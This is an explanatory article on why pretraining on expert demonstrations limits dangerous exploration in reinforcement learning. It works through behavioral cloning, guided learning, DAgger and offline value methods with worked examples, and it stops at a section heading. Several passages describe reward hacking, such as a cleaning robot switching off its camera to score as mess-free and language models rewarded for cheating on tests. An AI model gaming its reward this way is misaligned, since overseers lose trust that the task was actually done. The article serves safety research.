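# Why pretraining on expert behavior reduces dangerous exploration

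## Exploration, its dangers and what expert behavior can change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and gradually shifts toward behavior that earns more reward. Engineers use the method on game-playing programs, robots and, at scale since 2022, large language models. An agent that does not know what an action leads to often finds out only by taking it, and some actions do damage.

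One common remedy is to train the agent, before trial and error begins, on records of a person or some other trusted actor doing the task. The agent then starts with mostly sensible habits, and most of what it tries afterward is close to them. Staying close to these habits keeps the agent away from disasters, but may also prevent it from finding good ideas that nobody has demonstrated.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

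Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, use an office-cleaning robot as their running example, and it serves well for the vocabulary. The state is the robot's situation at a given moment. An action is something it can do next, such as driving forward or lowering the mop. The reward is a number that follows each action, perhaps one point per mess removed. The policy is the rule by which the robot picks actions, usually a probability distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$ over the actions $a$ available in each state $s$. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards from now on:

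$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to maximize the return rather than the next reward, because an action can have good or bad effects long after the agent takes it.

A language model fits the same scheme. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy as the model itself. The reward typically comes once, at the end, such as a point for a correct final answer. Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens.

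### How an agent explores

Nobody tells the agent which action is best. It estimates how good each action is from the rewards it has seen. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it could keep choosing a mediocre one forever because it had never tried the better one. So it has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know.

The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random one. *Learning to Play* (2026) uses the example $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the agent takes the best-looking action nine times in ten and a random other action one time in ten. The random draw ignores how bad the other action looks. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) compares two-action cases in which the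 draw includes both actions, so the agent takes the worse one 5% of the time, whether the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration instead makes the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(\hat{R}/\tau)$, where $\hat{R}$ is the estimated reward and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that sets how evenly the agent spreads its tries. With $\tau = 1$, the action estimated at 4.9 gets 45% of the tries and the one estimated at 1 gets almost none. This helps only once the agent has a reliable estimate, which it lacks for any action it has never taken.

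Random actions also rarely form a long, useful sequence. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report that a random agent leaves the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge only once every few million steps. Rewards in the game lie hundreds of steps apart, with deadly obstacles between them. To encourage exploration, they train the agent to maximize $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the game's reward and $i_t$ is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Where a program can count visits, the bonus can be $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, with $n(s)$ the number of visits to state $s$. In a large environment almost every state is new, so Burda and colleagues measure novelty with two neural networks instead. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other trains on screens the agent has already seen to predict those numbers.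 The bonus is its prediction error, which is large on screens unlike the ones it trained on. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies the technique to language models, computing the bonus from the model's internal activations.

Neither method accounts for danger. Amodei and colleagues add that exploration that follows a coherent long-term plan could do more harm than random actions, since a bad plan carried through gets further than a single bad move. The bonus-driven agents in Montezuma's Revenge behaved somewhat like this. Once they had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull, walking between laser gates and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. In one recorded episode, the bonus also spiked when the agent lost a life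 or narrowly escaped an enemy. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, a novelty bonus rewards a competent agent for danger in particular, because the safe states are no longer new to it.

### Three dangers under one word

People use "dangerous exploration" for at least three different problems.

One danger of exploration is harm done while learning. A cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Even if the reward is correct and the robot learns the right lesson from the accident, the harm has already been done. Learning about danger from experience can also take many accidents. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) built a drone solely to fly into objects and crashed it 11,500 times to gather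 training data for obstacle avoidance. Those crashes were deliberate data collection, not reinforcement learning, but they give an idea of how many accidents may be needed.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state the requirement formally. Every action carries a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost $J_c$ must stay within a budget $d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ of every training episode:

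$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for all } n = 1, \dots, N.$$

An agent may perform poorly during training and make up for it later. It may not exceed the cost budget even in episode one.

Reward hacking is a different problem, in which the agent discovers a way to earn the proxy reward (the reward that training actually measures) without doing the task. *Parenting* (2019) distinguishes unsafe exploration, which it defines as performing dangerous actions during the search for good behavior, from reward hacking, which exploits an unintended optimum of a naively specified reward. For example, a robot that earns points for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. The first time it does so may hurt nobody, but the score goes up, and training then makes the behavior more frequent. Exploration matters because a learning algorithm mostly reinforces only what the agent has tried, so an agent that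 never stumbles on a hack generally does not learn it.

Another danger is that the final policy keeps the harmful behavior. The cause is often a reward hack, and Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward will tend to keep exploiting it. But harmful behavior can also persist without a hack. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase in its path every time, because doing so doesn't lower its reward. Hacks also don't always last until the end of training, because designers sometimes notice them and fix the reward.

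A simulator prevents harm during learning, as long as the learning stays inside it. In an Atari game the worst result is a lost score. Burda and colleagues therefore let the novelty bonus count past "game over", so that the agent would not become too cautious about dying. That is sensible in a game but would be a terrible choice for a real helicopter. Simulators don't prevent reward hacking and may make it easier, because agents can exploit software glitches. A policy that relies on a hack, or ignores vases, keeps doing so when someone installs it in a real robot. Some learning also usually has to continue outside the simulator, where exploration can again cause accidents. Amodei and colleagues expected that real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation.

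Much language-model training is like training in the simulator. A wrong answer to a practice algebra problem harms nobody, so the concern is mostly about reward hacking and the final policy. But exploration itself can do harm when a model in training can run commands or send messages that reach outside systems.

### The 2016 proposal

Engineers have long programmed in safeguards against obvious dangers. For example, they program a robot helicopter to override its policy and gain altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues observe that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. Nobody could list everything that could go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid. An expert's behavior contains some of the same knowledge about what to avoid, without anyone having to list the dangers.

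"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes six lines of research on safe exploration, one of which is to use demonstrations. The more ambitious version would avoid exploration altogether. The algorithm would learn from examples of near-optimal behavior, either by inferring the reward that the expert seems to pursue (inverse reinforcement learning) or by learning to act like the expert (apprenticeship learning). In the more modest version, a small set of demonstrations supplies a baseline policy, and during further learning "exploration away from the baseline policy can be limited in magnitude." Amodei and colleagues added little detail to this proposal. They suggested that it might work, but ran no experiment on it and did not say how to measure the magnitude. In their discussion of side effects, they make a related suggestion to begin with a policy that is known to be safe but mediocre and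 improve it from there.

Inverse reinforcement learning is badly underdetermined, as *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* points out, because many different rewards lead to the same optimal behavior. An expert who never brings the mop near the outlet doesn't show how bad that would be, and an agent that must infer the reward needs to know. Merely staying close to what the expert did partly avoids this problem, because the agent can be safe without that knowledge.

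The proposal addresses harm that an agent does while it is learning. The same paper lists ten possible defenses against reward hacking, but staying near a demonstrated policy is not one of them. The closest is learning the reward function in advance, possibly from demonstrations, and then freezing it. Language model developers later kept models close to a starting policy to counter reward hacking too, but the 2016 argument does not cover that use.

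### Measuring how far a policy moves

To limit a departure one has to measure it, and three concepts do most of this work.

The support of a policy is the set of actions it gives a probability above zero, and the support of a dataset is the set of actions it contains. An agent that samples from a policy can never act outside the policy's support. This rules out very little for language models, because their last computational step gives every possible token a probability above zero, so every text is in the support, however unlikely.

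Coverage is the amount of probability that a policy or dataset gives to the behavior one wants to learn. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines it for language models as the probability that a pretrained model puts on high-quality responses. It argues that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed, and for the simpler method of drawing many answers and keeping the best. If a model gives probability $p$ to a good answer, the chance of at least one good answer in $k$ independent samples is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A hundred samples will include a good answer 63% of the time if $p$ is 1%, but only 0.01% of the time if $p$ is one in a million, which leaves training almost nothing to reinforce.

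The formula also applies to harmful answers and reward hacks. If the starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a hack in each sample, the chance of at least one hack in a million samples is still 63%.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) puts a number on how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The result is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the order of the distributions. For example, an agent might have one safe and one dangerous action, and we can compare a reference policy, frozen at the start, with the policy after some training.

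| Reference policy (safe, dangerous) | New policy (safe, dangerous) | D(new ‖ reference) | D(reference ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

In the top row, the dangerous action has become 500 times as likely. With the new policy first, the sum is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.001)$, and the factor of 500 gets a weight of one half because the new policy takes that action half the time. With the reference first, the same factor gets a weight of one in a thousand and adds almost nothing. So $D(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{reference})$ is large when the agent starts regularly taking an action the reference almost never took, and infinite when it takes an action the reference never takes. It stays small when the agent only stops doing something the reference did often, as in the bottom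 row.

Neither order of the divergence measures harm, since swapping the labels "safe" and "dangerous" would leave every number in the table the same. A small divergence can also accompany a large change in risk. For example, raising the probability of the dangerous action from 0.001 to 0.01 means ten times as many accidents, but $D(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{reference})$ is only 0.014 nats.

### Four ways to narrow what the agent tries

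Expert behavior, or recorded behavior more generally, can restrict exploration through four mechanisms:

- An agent that first learns to predict what the demonstrator would do in each situation, a method called behavioral cloning, starts out competent and has less need of blind attempts.
- An agent that learns from recorded data can distrust actions the data seldom or never shows by giving them low value estimates, which researchers call pessimism.
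- An agent that explores in the real world can hand control to a trusted policy whenever its own next action looks too risky.
- Training can hold the policy near its start, either with a KL penalty that lowers the reward as the policy moves away, or because the agent draws its samples from its own current policy and so mostly sees behavior it already favors.

The word "expert" fits robots better than it fits language models. A driving dataset usually comes from people who can drive. Yang and colleagues describe language model pretraining as predicting the next token in "massive and diverse text corpora", which contain human behavior of every quality, including flawed proofs, malware and abuse as well as sound proofs, careful code and good advice. Developers then fine-tune the model on curated pairs of instructions and responses, which are closer to expert demonstrations. But the base model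 still gives some probability to cheating on a test as well as to solving it, and reinforcement learning can raise either probability, depending on which behavior is rewarded.

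## Starting from demonstrations instead of random trial and error

Expert behavior helps a reinforcement learning agent most at the beginning of training, when the agent would otherwise act at random. The usual approach is behavioral cloning, followed by trial and error starting from the cloned policy.

### How behavioral cloning works

Engineers record an expert doing the task and cut the recordings into pairs, each consisting of a state $s$ and the action $a$ that the expert took there. They then adjust the policy until it gives the recorded actions as much probability as possible. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, write the objective as

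$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi^E}\Big[\sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \ln \pi(a \mid s)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is one recorded attempt by the expert policy $\pi^E$. With four actions to choose from, a policy that guesses uniformly scores $\ln 0.25 = -1.39$ on each pair. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.95 scores $-0.05$. If there are few enough states to list, the best solution is simply to count. An expert who turned left on 19 of 20 visits to a junction yields a clone that turns left there 95% of the time. A neural network does roughly the same thing, and also extends it to states that resemble the recorded ones.

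Rewards and costs appear nowhere in this objective, so the clone copies the expert's caution without any estimate of the danger.

In the simplest form of the next stage, the agent follows the cloned policy and collects rewards, and training raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than usual. The agent still explores because it sometimes samples a less likely action.

A policy cloned from demonstrations can lose its good start once reinforcement learning begins. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also use a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state and action, and cloning doesn't produce one. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) paired a moderately good policy with a randomly initialized value function and continued training. Performance fell because the untrained value function gave such poor feedback that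 the policy lost what it had learned.

### A ten-step task

Suppose a robot has to take ten correct steps in a row. Of the four actions available at each step, one advances the robot, two end the attempt harmlessly, and one destroys it. How many robots will be destroyed before the first success?

Call the probability of advancing $q$ and the probability of the fatal action $d$. An attempt succeeds with probability $p = q^{10}$, so the expected number of failed attempts before the first success is $(1-p)/p$. A failure is fatal with probability $d/(1-q)$. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of destroyed robots:

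$$\frac{1-q^{10}}{q^{10}} \times \frac{d}{1-q}.$$

An agent that picks uniformly at random completes all ten steps with probability $q^{10} = 1/1{,}048{,}576$, so it fails an average of 1,048,575 times before its first success. A third of those failures are fatal, so the expected loss is $1{,}048{,}575 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 349{,}525$ robots. At each step, a cloned policy might advance with probability 0.95, err harmlessly with probability 0.04 and err fatally with probability 0.01. It would then succeed on 59.9% of its attempts and fail an average of 0.670 times before its first success. A fifth of those failures would be fatal, so the expected loss would be $0.670 \times 0.2 = 0.13$ robots.

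The table adds a third agent that avoids the fatal action as well as the clone does but has no other information about how to act.

| Policy | Advance, harmless, fatal | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that an attempt destroys the robot | Robots destroyed before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 33% | 349,525 |
| Cautious but ignorant | 0.33, 0.66, 0.01 | 1 in 65,292 | 1.5% | about 970 |
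| Cloned | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 60% | 8% | 0.13 |

Each attempt by the clone is only about a quarter as likely to destroy the robot as a random attempt. Nearly all of the improvement comes from needing fewer attempts. The cautious agent has a lower risk per attempt than the clone because its attempts usually end after a step or two, but it fails so many times that it still destroys about 970 robots. In this example, competence prevents more damage than caution does. However, the clone's 8% risk of destroying a robot on each attempt continues after its first success, so 1,000 attempts would destroy about 80 robots if the policy didn't improve.

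The comparison is somewhat unfair to trial and error, because the random agent learns nothing from its failures. An agent that remembered the result of every action at every step would lose only five robots on average, since at each step it has an even chance of trying the fatal action before the correct one. That works when the agent meets the same ten states repeatedly. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it has to generalize from its accidents and may need many of them.

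### A shortcut the expert never took

In a variant of this task, one of the two harmless actions at the first step leads to a better side path, which reaches the goal in three steps instead of ten. Each step on the side path again has one action that advances, two that end the attempt and one that is fatal. The expert never took this path, so the clone gives each of the three necessary actions a probability of 0.02.

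The random agent takes the shortcut on one attempt in $4^3 = 64$. The clone takes it with probability $0.02^3$, or once in 125,000 attempts. Further training makes this worse. As successes on the familiar route accumulate, the probability of the familiar action might rise from 0.95 to 0.99. If the probabilities of the other three actions shrink in proportion, the chance of taking the shortcut falls to one in 15.6 million.

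On this new target, the clone isn't even the safer agent. The random agent destroys a robot on about 41% of its attempts, which comes to 26 robots before it first completes the shortcut. The clone destroys one on 8% of its attempts, but it needs so many that it would go through about 10,000. Demonstrations reduce the damage done on the way to behavior that resembles the expert's. For behavior that doesn't, they may increase it, though in practice the engineers would stop long before then and never learn that the shortcut exists. (Agents that succeed without human data usually train in simulators, where failed attempts do no damage.)

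### Learning without deliberate exploration

The idea that demonstrations could replace exploration, rather than just shorten it, goes back to *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005). At the time, the algorithms with the best theoretical guarantees were the E³ family, which learn how a system responds by steering it toward states where they can't yet predict what will happen. Abbeel and Ng were working on an autonomous helicopter, and such a policy would fly it into conditions that cause a crash. In a chemical plant, they add, it might cause an explosion. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored too aggressively. He moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges to find the aircraft's limits, and the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air.

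Their alternative never explores on purpose:

1. A teacher performs the task a number of times while the engineers record all states and actions.
2. The algorithm uses all the data so far to fit a model of how the system responds, then computes a policy that is nearly optimal according to that model.
3. The engineers run the policy on the real system. If it does about as well as the teacher, they stop. If not, they add the new data to the old and go back to step 2.

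The method can work even when the model is wrong about most of the world. The teacher's data make the model accurate in the places the teacher goes, so it correctly predicts how well the teacher's policy would perform. The planner picks the policy that scores best in the model, so its choice must score at least as well there as the teacher's. If that policy then does clearly worse in reality, the model overrated it, which can only happen if the policy reached some states and actions that the model predicts badly. The failed trial supplies data about them. The model can mispredict each state and action only a limited number of times before it has enough data to predict them well, so the failures eventually stop. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, the algorithm comes close to the teacher's performance after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

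The proof assumes that the engineers know the reward, the possible states and actions, and how attempts begin, so only the system's response is unknown. It also assumes that the system either has a finite number of states or has a next state that is a linear function of the current action and known features of the current state, plus random noise. Finally, the planner must be able to find a near-optimal policy for any model, and the engineers must be able to run repeated trials. The teacher doesn't have to be good, because the guarantee is relative to the teacher's performance. Even bad demonstrations are enough if there are enough of them and they visit the parts of the state space a good policy needs. The number proven sufficient grows with the cube of the number of states and the fifth power of the task's length, and would exceed a trillion for the ten-step robot. The theorem therefore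 shows how the problem scales but can't help engineers decide how many flights to record.

The argument also bounds the number of trials but not the number of crashes. It depends on failed trials in badly modeled situations, and nothing in it prevents such a failure from wrecking the helicopter. For safety, Abbeel and Ng appeal to experience: policies designed to do the task well "tend to be more benign" than policies designed to explore the unknown. They had flown many dozens of the first kind, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the human pilot did.

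Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) combined the method with several later techniques to teach helicopters aerobatics from expert demonstrations. A helicopter performed "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic maneuver, after the expert had demonstrated only in-place flips. So demonstrations don't have to contain the exact behavior engineers want, if the engineers know how to build it from parts that were demonstrated.

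### Demonstrations and hard search

Uchendu and colleagues' method, JSRL, can use demonstrations without the model of the system that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs. A fixed guide policy, cloned from demonstrations or obtained in some other way, controls the first part of each attempt, and a learning policy controls the rest. At first the guide takes the agent nearly all the way to the goal, so the learning policy has to find only the last few steps. As the learning policy improves, it takes over earlier in each attempt, until it does the whole task alone.

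In the ten-step task, a perfect guide would bring the robot to the tenth step, where a random choice is right one time in four. On average, the learning policy should fail three times there, once fatally, before it first succeeds. It then starts from the ninth step, with the tenth already learned, and so on back to the first. That adds up to about ten destroyed robots, compared with 349,525 for random search from the start and 0.13 for the clone. The guide makes learning faster but does little to make each attempt safer, because a learning policy that starts from scratch still tries random actions wherever the guide leaves it.

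Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this speedup. A task like the ten-step one, which theorists call a combination lock, can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps when the agent explores by epsilon-greedy. With a guide, polynomial growth is enough. In the bound they derive for small environments, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data by 32 if everything else stays the same, whereas going from ten steps to twenty multiplies the random agent's attempts by about a million. The proof assumes that some constant $C$ satisfies

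$$P_{\text{optimal}}(x, h) \le C \cdot P_{\text{guide}}(x, h)$$

for every kind of state $x$ and every step $h$, where the two sides contain the probabilities that the optimal policy and the guide are in that kind of state at that step. In other words, the guide must regularly visit every kind of state that the optimal policy visits, though it may choose the wrong actions there. For a guide that never takes the shortcut, no finite $C$ is large enough, and the guarantee disappears.

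Uchendu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to lift any object from a table. With only 20 demonstrations, the clone succeeded 19% of the time. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm, QT-Opt, never learned the task, even with the demonstrations in its training data, but with a guide it reached 91%. With 20,000 demonstrations, cloning alone reached 92%, and the difference between cloning and guided learning almost vanished. Choosing the handover point at random worked nearly as well in the end as moving it back gradually, so most of the benefit seems to come from the states the guide reaches rather than the order in which training uses them. They warn that a bad guide, such as one trained to stand still in a maze, could make learning slower than random exploration. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies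 the same framework to landing rockets.

A much larger example of the principle comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gave its agent the same mouse and keyboard controls that people use, at 20 actions per second. Under these controls, collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the agent is facing a tree. If a random agent attacks half the time, its chance of making 60 attacks in a row is $(1/2)^{60}$, less than one in $10^{18}$.

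The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play, recorded their inputs, and used about 2,000 hours of this data to train a model that infers the keys from the video. The model uses later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the inference much easier than predicting what a player will do next. The researchers used this model to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy on the labeled video by ordinary behavioral cloning.

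The agent was trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. Starting from random behavior, it earned almost no reward and never learned to gather logs reliably. Starting from the clone, it learned every step up to mining iron ore and building furnaces, but got stuck on smelting the iron. Baker and colleagues think the clone was too unlikely to smelt iron for reinforcement learning to discover that step. When they fine-tuned the clone on videos of the early game before reinforcement learning, the agent got past smelting and made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent also needed a KL penalty that kept it close to the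 cloned policy. Without the penalty, it stalled early, probably because it forgot skills before it had a chance to use them.

Both projects show that demonstrations make a hard search feasible, but they provide little evidence about danger because neither counted accidents. The deep mines contain lava and enemies, but Baker and colleagues measured the items their agent collected, not how often it died. The robot arm was simulated. Less searching should still mean fewer accidents, as in the ten-step task.

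### Small errors that compound

The ten-step task is easier than controlling a real robot in one respect. Any mistake ends the attempt, so the clone never has to act in a situation that the expert didn't face. A real robot that drifts slightly off course has to keep going, in a state that its training data may not contain. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further off course.

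Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose that a task lasts $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the clone disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. Then its total cost satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a task of 100 steps, we would expect only one mistake if the robot returned to the expert's path each time. If it never recovers, the expected loss can approach $0.01 \times (100 + 99 + \dots + 1) = 50.5$ steps, about half the task. The bound describes the worst case, but in some tasks the loss does grow with the square of $T$.

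More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a clone to steer a kart around a track floating in space. The kart kept falling off at about the same rate as they added more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, and the clone would get stuck when it was right up against one.

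DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) solves this by collecting expert labels for the situations the learner gets into. The first round is ordinary cloning. In later rounds the learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the right action, and the algorithm retrains the policy on everything collected so far. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off.

DAgger puts a half-trained policy in control while the expert only labels the correct actions, which is harmless in a racing game but a drawback for dangerous tasks. Ross and colleagues allow the expert to take control some of the time, but they added this option to collect more useful data, and in the kart experiment the learner drove alone after the first round.

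A related weakness is that the guarantee helps least with irrecoverable mistakes, which are the most important to prevent. DAgger replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the improvement is large. When the mistake has destroyed the robot, no expert can recover, so $u$ may be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

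Hoang and colleagues address the gaps in expert data differently. They label the agent's own attempts as good or bad based on each attempt's reward and cost, and train the policy to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones. This teaches the agent about danger directly, but some policy has to produce the bad attempts first.

### Actions that the clone misses

Cloning can also fail in states the expert visits. Suppose that in some state the expert takes an unusual action 5% of the time, and that this action solves the hard cases. If the dataset contains 20 visits to that state, the chance that the action never appears is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If it never appears, a clone that estimates probabilities by counting actions gives it a probability of zero, and reinforcement learning cannot reward it because the agent never tries it.

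In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove that this can ruin later training. They construct tasks in which, if the demonstrations are too few, at least half of all possible datasets yield a clone whose support contains no policy nearly as good as the demonstrator's. Further attempts with that clone can't fix this, however many are made. This is somewhat surprising, because counting is close to the best way to learn from demonstrations if the clone won't be trained further.

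Mixing in random actions solves the problem in principle, but at a price. Random noise does the most harm in states where the expert was consistent and the clone already knows what to do. To keep the clone's performance, the noise has to be so weak that missing actions still turn up very rarely. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore add variety only where the data leaves room for doubt. In a small environment with $A$ actions, they compute

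$$\hat\pi^{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a) + 1}{N(s) + A},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times the dataset visits the state and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the demonstrator took action $a$ there. With four actions, one that never appears in 20 visits gets a probability of $1/24$, about 4%. After 2,000 visits without it, the figure is 0.05%. They then mix a little of this policy into the ordinary clone, and prove that the mixture keeps the clone's performance guarantee while covering the demonstrator's actions far better than random noise does.

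For robots, where visits can't be counted, Wagenmaker and colleagues train many predictors on resampled versions of the dataset and measure how much the predictors disagree. They add noise of that size to the recorded actions and train a policy on the result. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, both kinds of clone started with similar success rates, 22% and 24%. The researchers then collected 2,000 practice attempts per task and used them to learn which of several sampled actions to take. This raised the ordinary clone to 36% and the new one to 63%. With a real robot arm and ten demonstrations of putting a toy ear of corn into a pot, the ordinary clone went from 3 successes in 20 to 5, and the new one from 7 to 13. Those are small numbers, but a second task with a banana gave a similar result.

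It is less clear that better exploration explains the gain. In a separate test on a simulated lifting task, practicing with the ordinary clone and then sampling actions from the new one for final use worked just as well (83%) as using the new one throughout (81%). The wider choice of actions in final use mattered more than the variety of experience during practice.

The formula also treats a useful action that the expert happened not to show the same as a fatal one that the expert carefully avoided. After 20 flawless demonstrations of the ten-step task, a clone that sets its action probabilities by counting the expert's actions would never destroy a robot. The mixture that Wagenmaker and colleagues recommend in theory gives the fatal action a probability of about 0.4% at every step, or roughly one destroyed robot for every 22 successes.

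## Learning from a fixed dataset and distrusting what it does not show

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment, also has to assume something about actions missing from the data. Most methods now assume that those actions would turn out badly. Unlike cloning, offline learning uses the recorded rewards, so it can do better than whoever produced the data. The agent doesn't act during training, so it can cause harm only once the policy is deployed.

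### Why ordinary value learning fails

Many offline methods build on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterward. For each recorded step, in which the action brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum covers every action available in $s'$, including those that nobody took there. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, when values are stored in a table, an unrecorded action may have the highest value only because its random starting value was high. A neural network can also give such an action a high value, and nothing in the data corrects it.

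The ten-step robot example applies here too, with a reward of 1 for finishing the task, no discounting and a large set of flawless demonstrations. At the last step, the data show that the expert's action is worth 1. The other three actions are worth 0, but they never appear in the data, so the network's estimates of their values may be wrong. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each estimate has a 16% chance of exceeding 1, and the chance that at least one of the three does is $1 - 0.8413^3 \approx 40\%$.

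The problem is much worse over the whole task. Each step's target contains the maximum from the next step, so an overestimate at step ten raises the values of the recorded actions that lead there. The robot follows the expert's path to the most overestimated of the 30 unrecorded actions, then takes that action. It avoids this only if all 30 guesses are below 1, which happens 0.6% of the time. Its estimated return averages about 2.04, although no policy can earn more than 1. A third of the unrecorded actions are fatal, so the first attempt destroys the robot 33% of the time, as often as random behavior would. A clone trained by counting on the same demonstrations would make no mistakes.

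An agent that could act would soon discover that it had overestimated an action, because it would try the action, receive no reward and lower its estimate. An agent learning offline can't try the action to correct its estimate, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't help.

A single observation can mislead the agent too. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) consider two actions with average rewards of 1 and 0, where each observed reward includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset contains the better action many times and the worse one once. An agent that picks the action with the higher recorded average has about a 16% chance of choosing the worse one, and adding more records of the better action doesn't reduce that chance to zero.

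Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this kind of error spurious correlation, in which the data happen to make an irrelevant course of action look good. Pessimism can remove it. No algorithm can remove what they call intrinsic uncertainty, which arises when the data contain too little about what the best policy would do.

### Keeping the chosen actions near the data

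One family of remedies restricts the policy. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced batch-constrained Q-learning in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Their algorithm first trains a model to generate actions like those in the data, then picks the highest-valued action from a handful of the model's suggestions, with small adjustments. In a later version for tasks with a short list of actions, a clone $G(a \mid s)$ decides which actions are eligible:

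$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a \mid s)} > \tau.$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.3, an action qualifies if it is at least 30% as common as the most common one. If the recorded drivers turned left 60% of the time and right 40%, both turns qualify and the algorithm picks the one with the higher estimated return. In the ten-step task, only the expert's action qualifies. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) describes a simpler successor that trains the policy to choose high-valued actions. Instead of excluding rare actions, it penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one.

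These constraints depend on how often people took an action, regardless of how it turned out. An unusual action that the expert takes 5% of the time, and that solves the hard cases, would fail the 0.3 test even if the recorded rewards showed that it worked. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes policy constraints as so strict that they can prevent the agent from learning the best policy. If the data come from a bad driver, the constraints also keep the agent close to that driver's habits.

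### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

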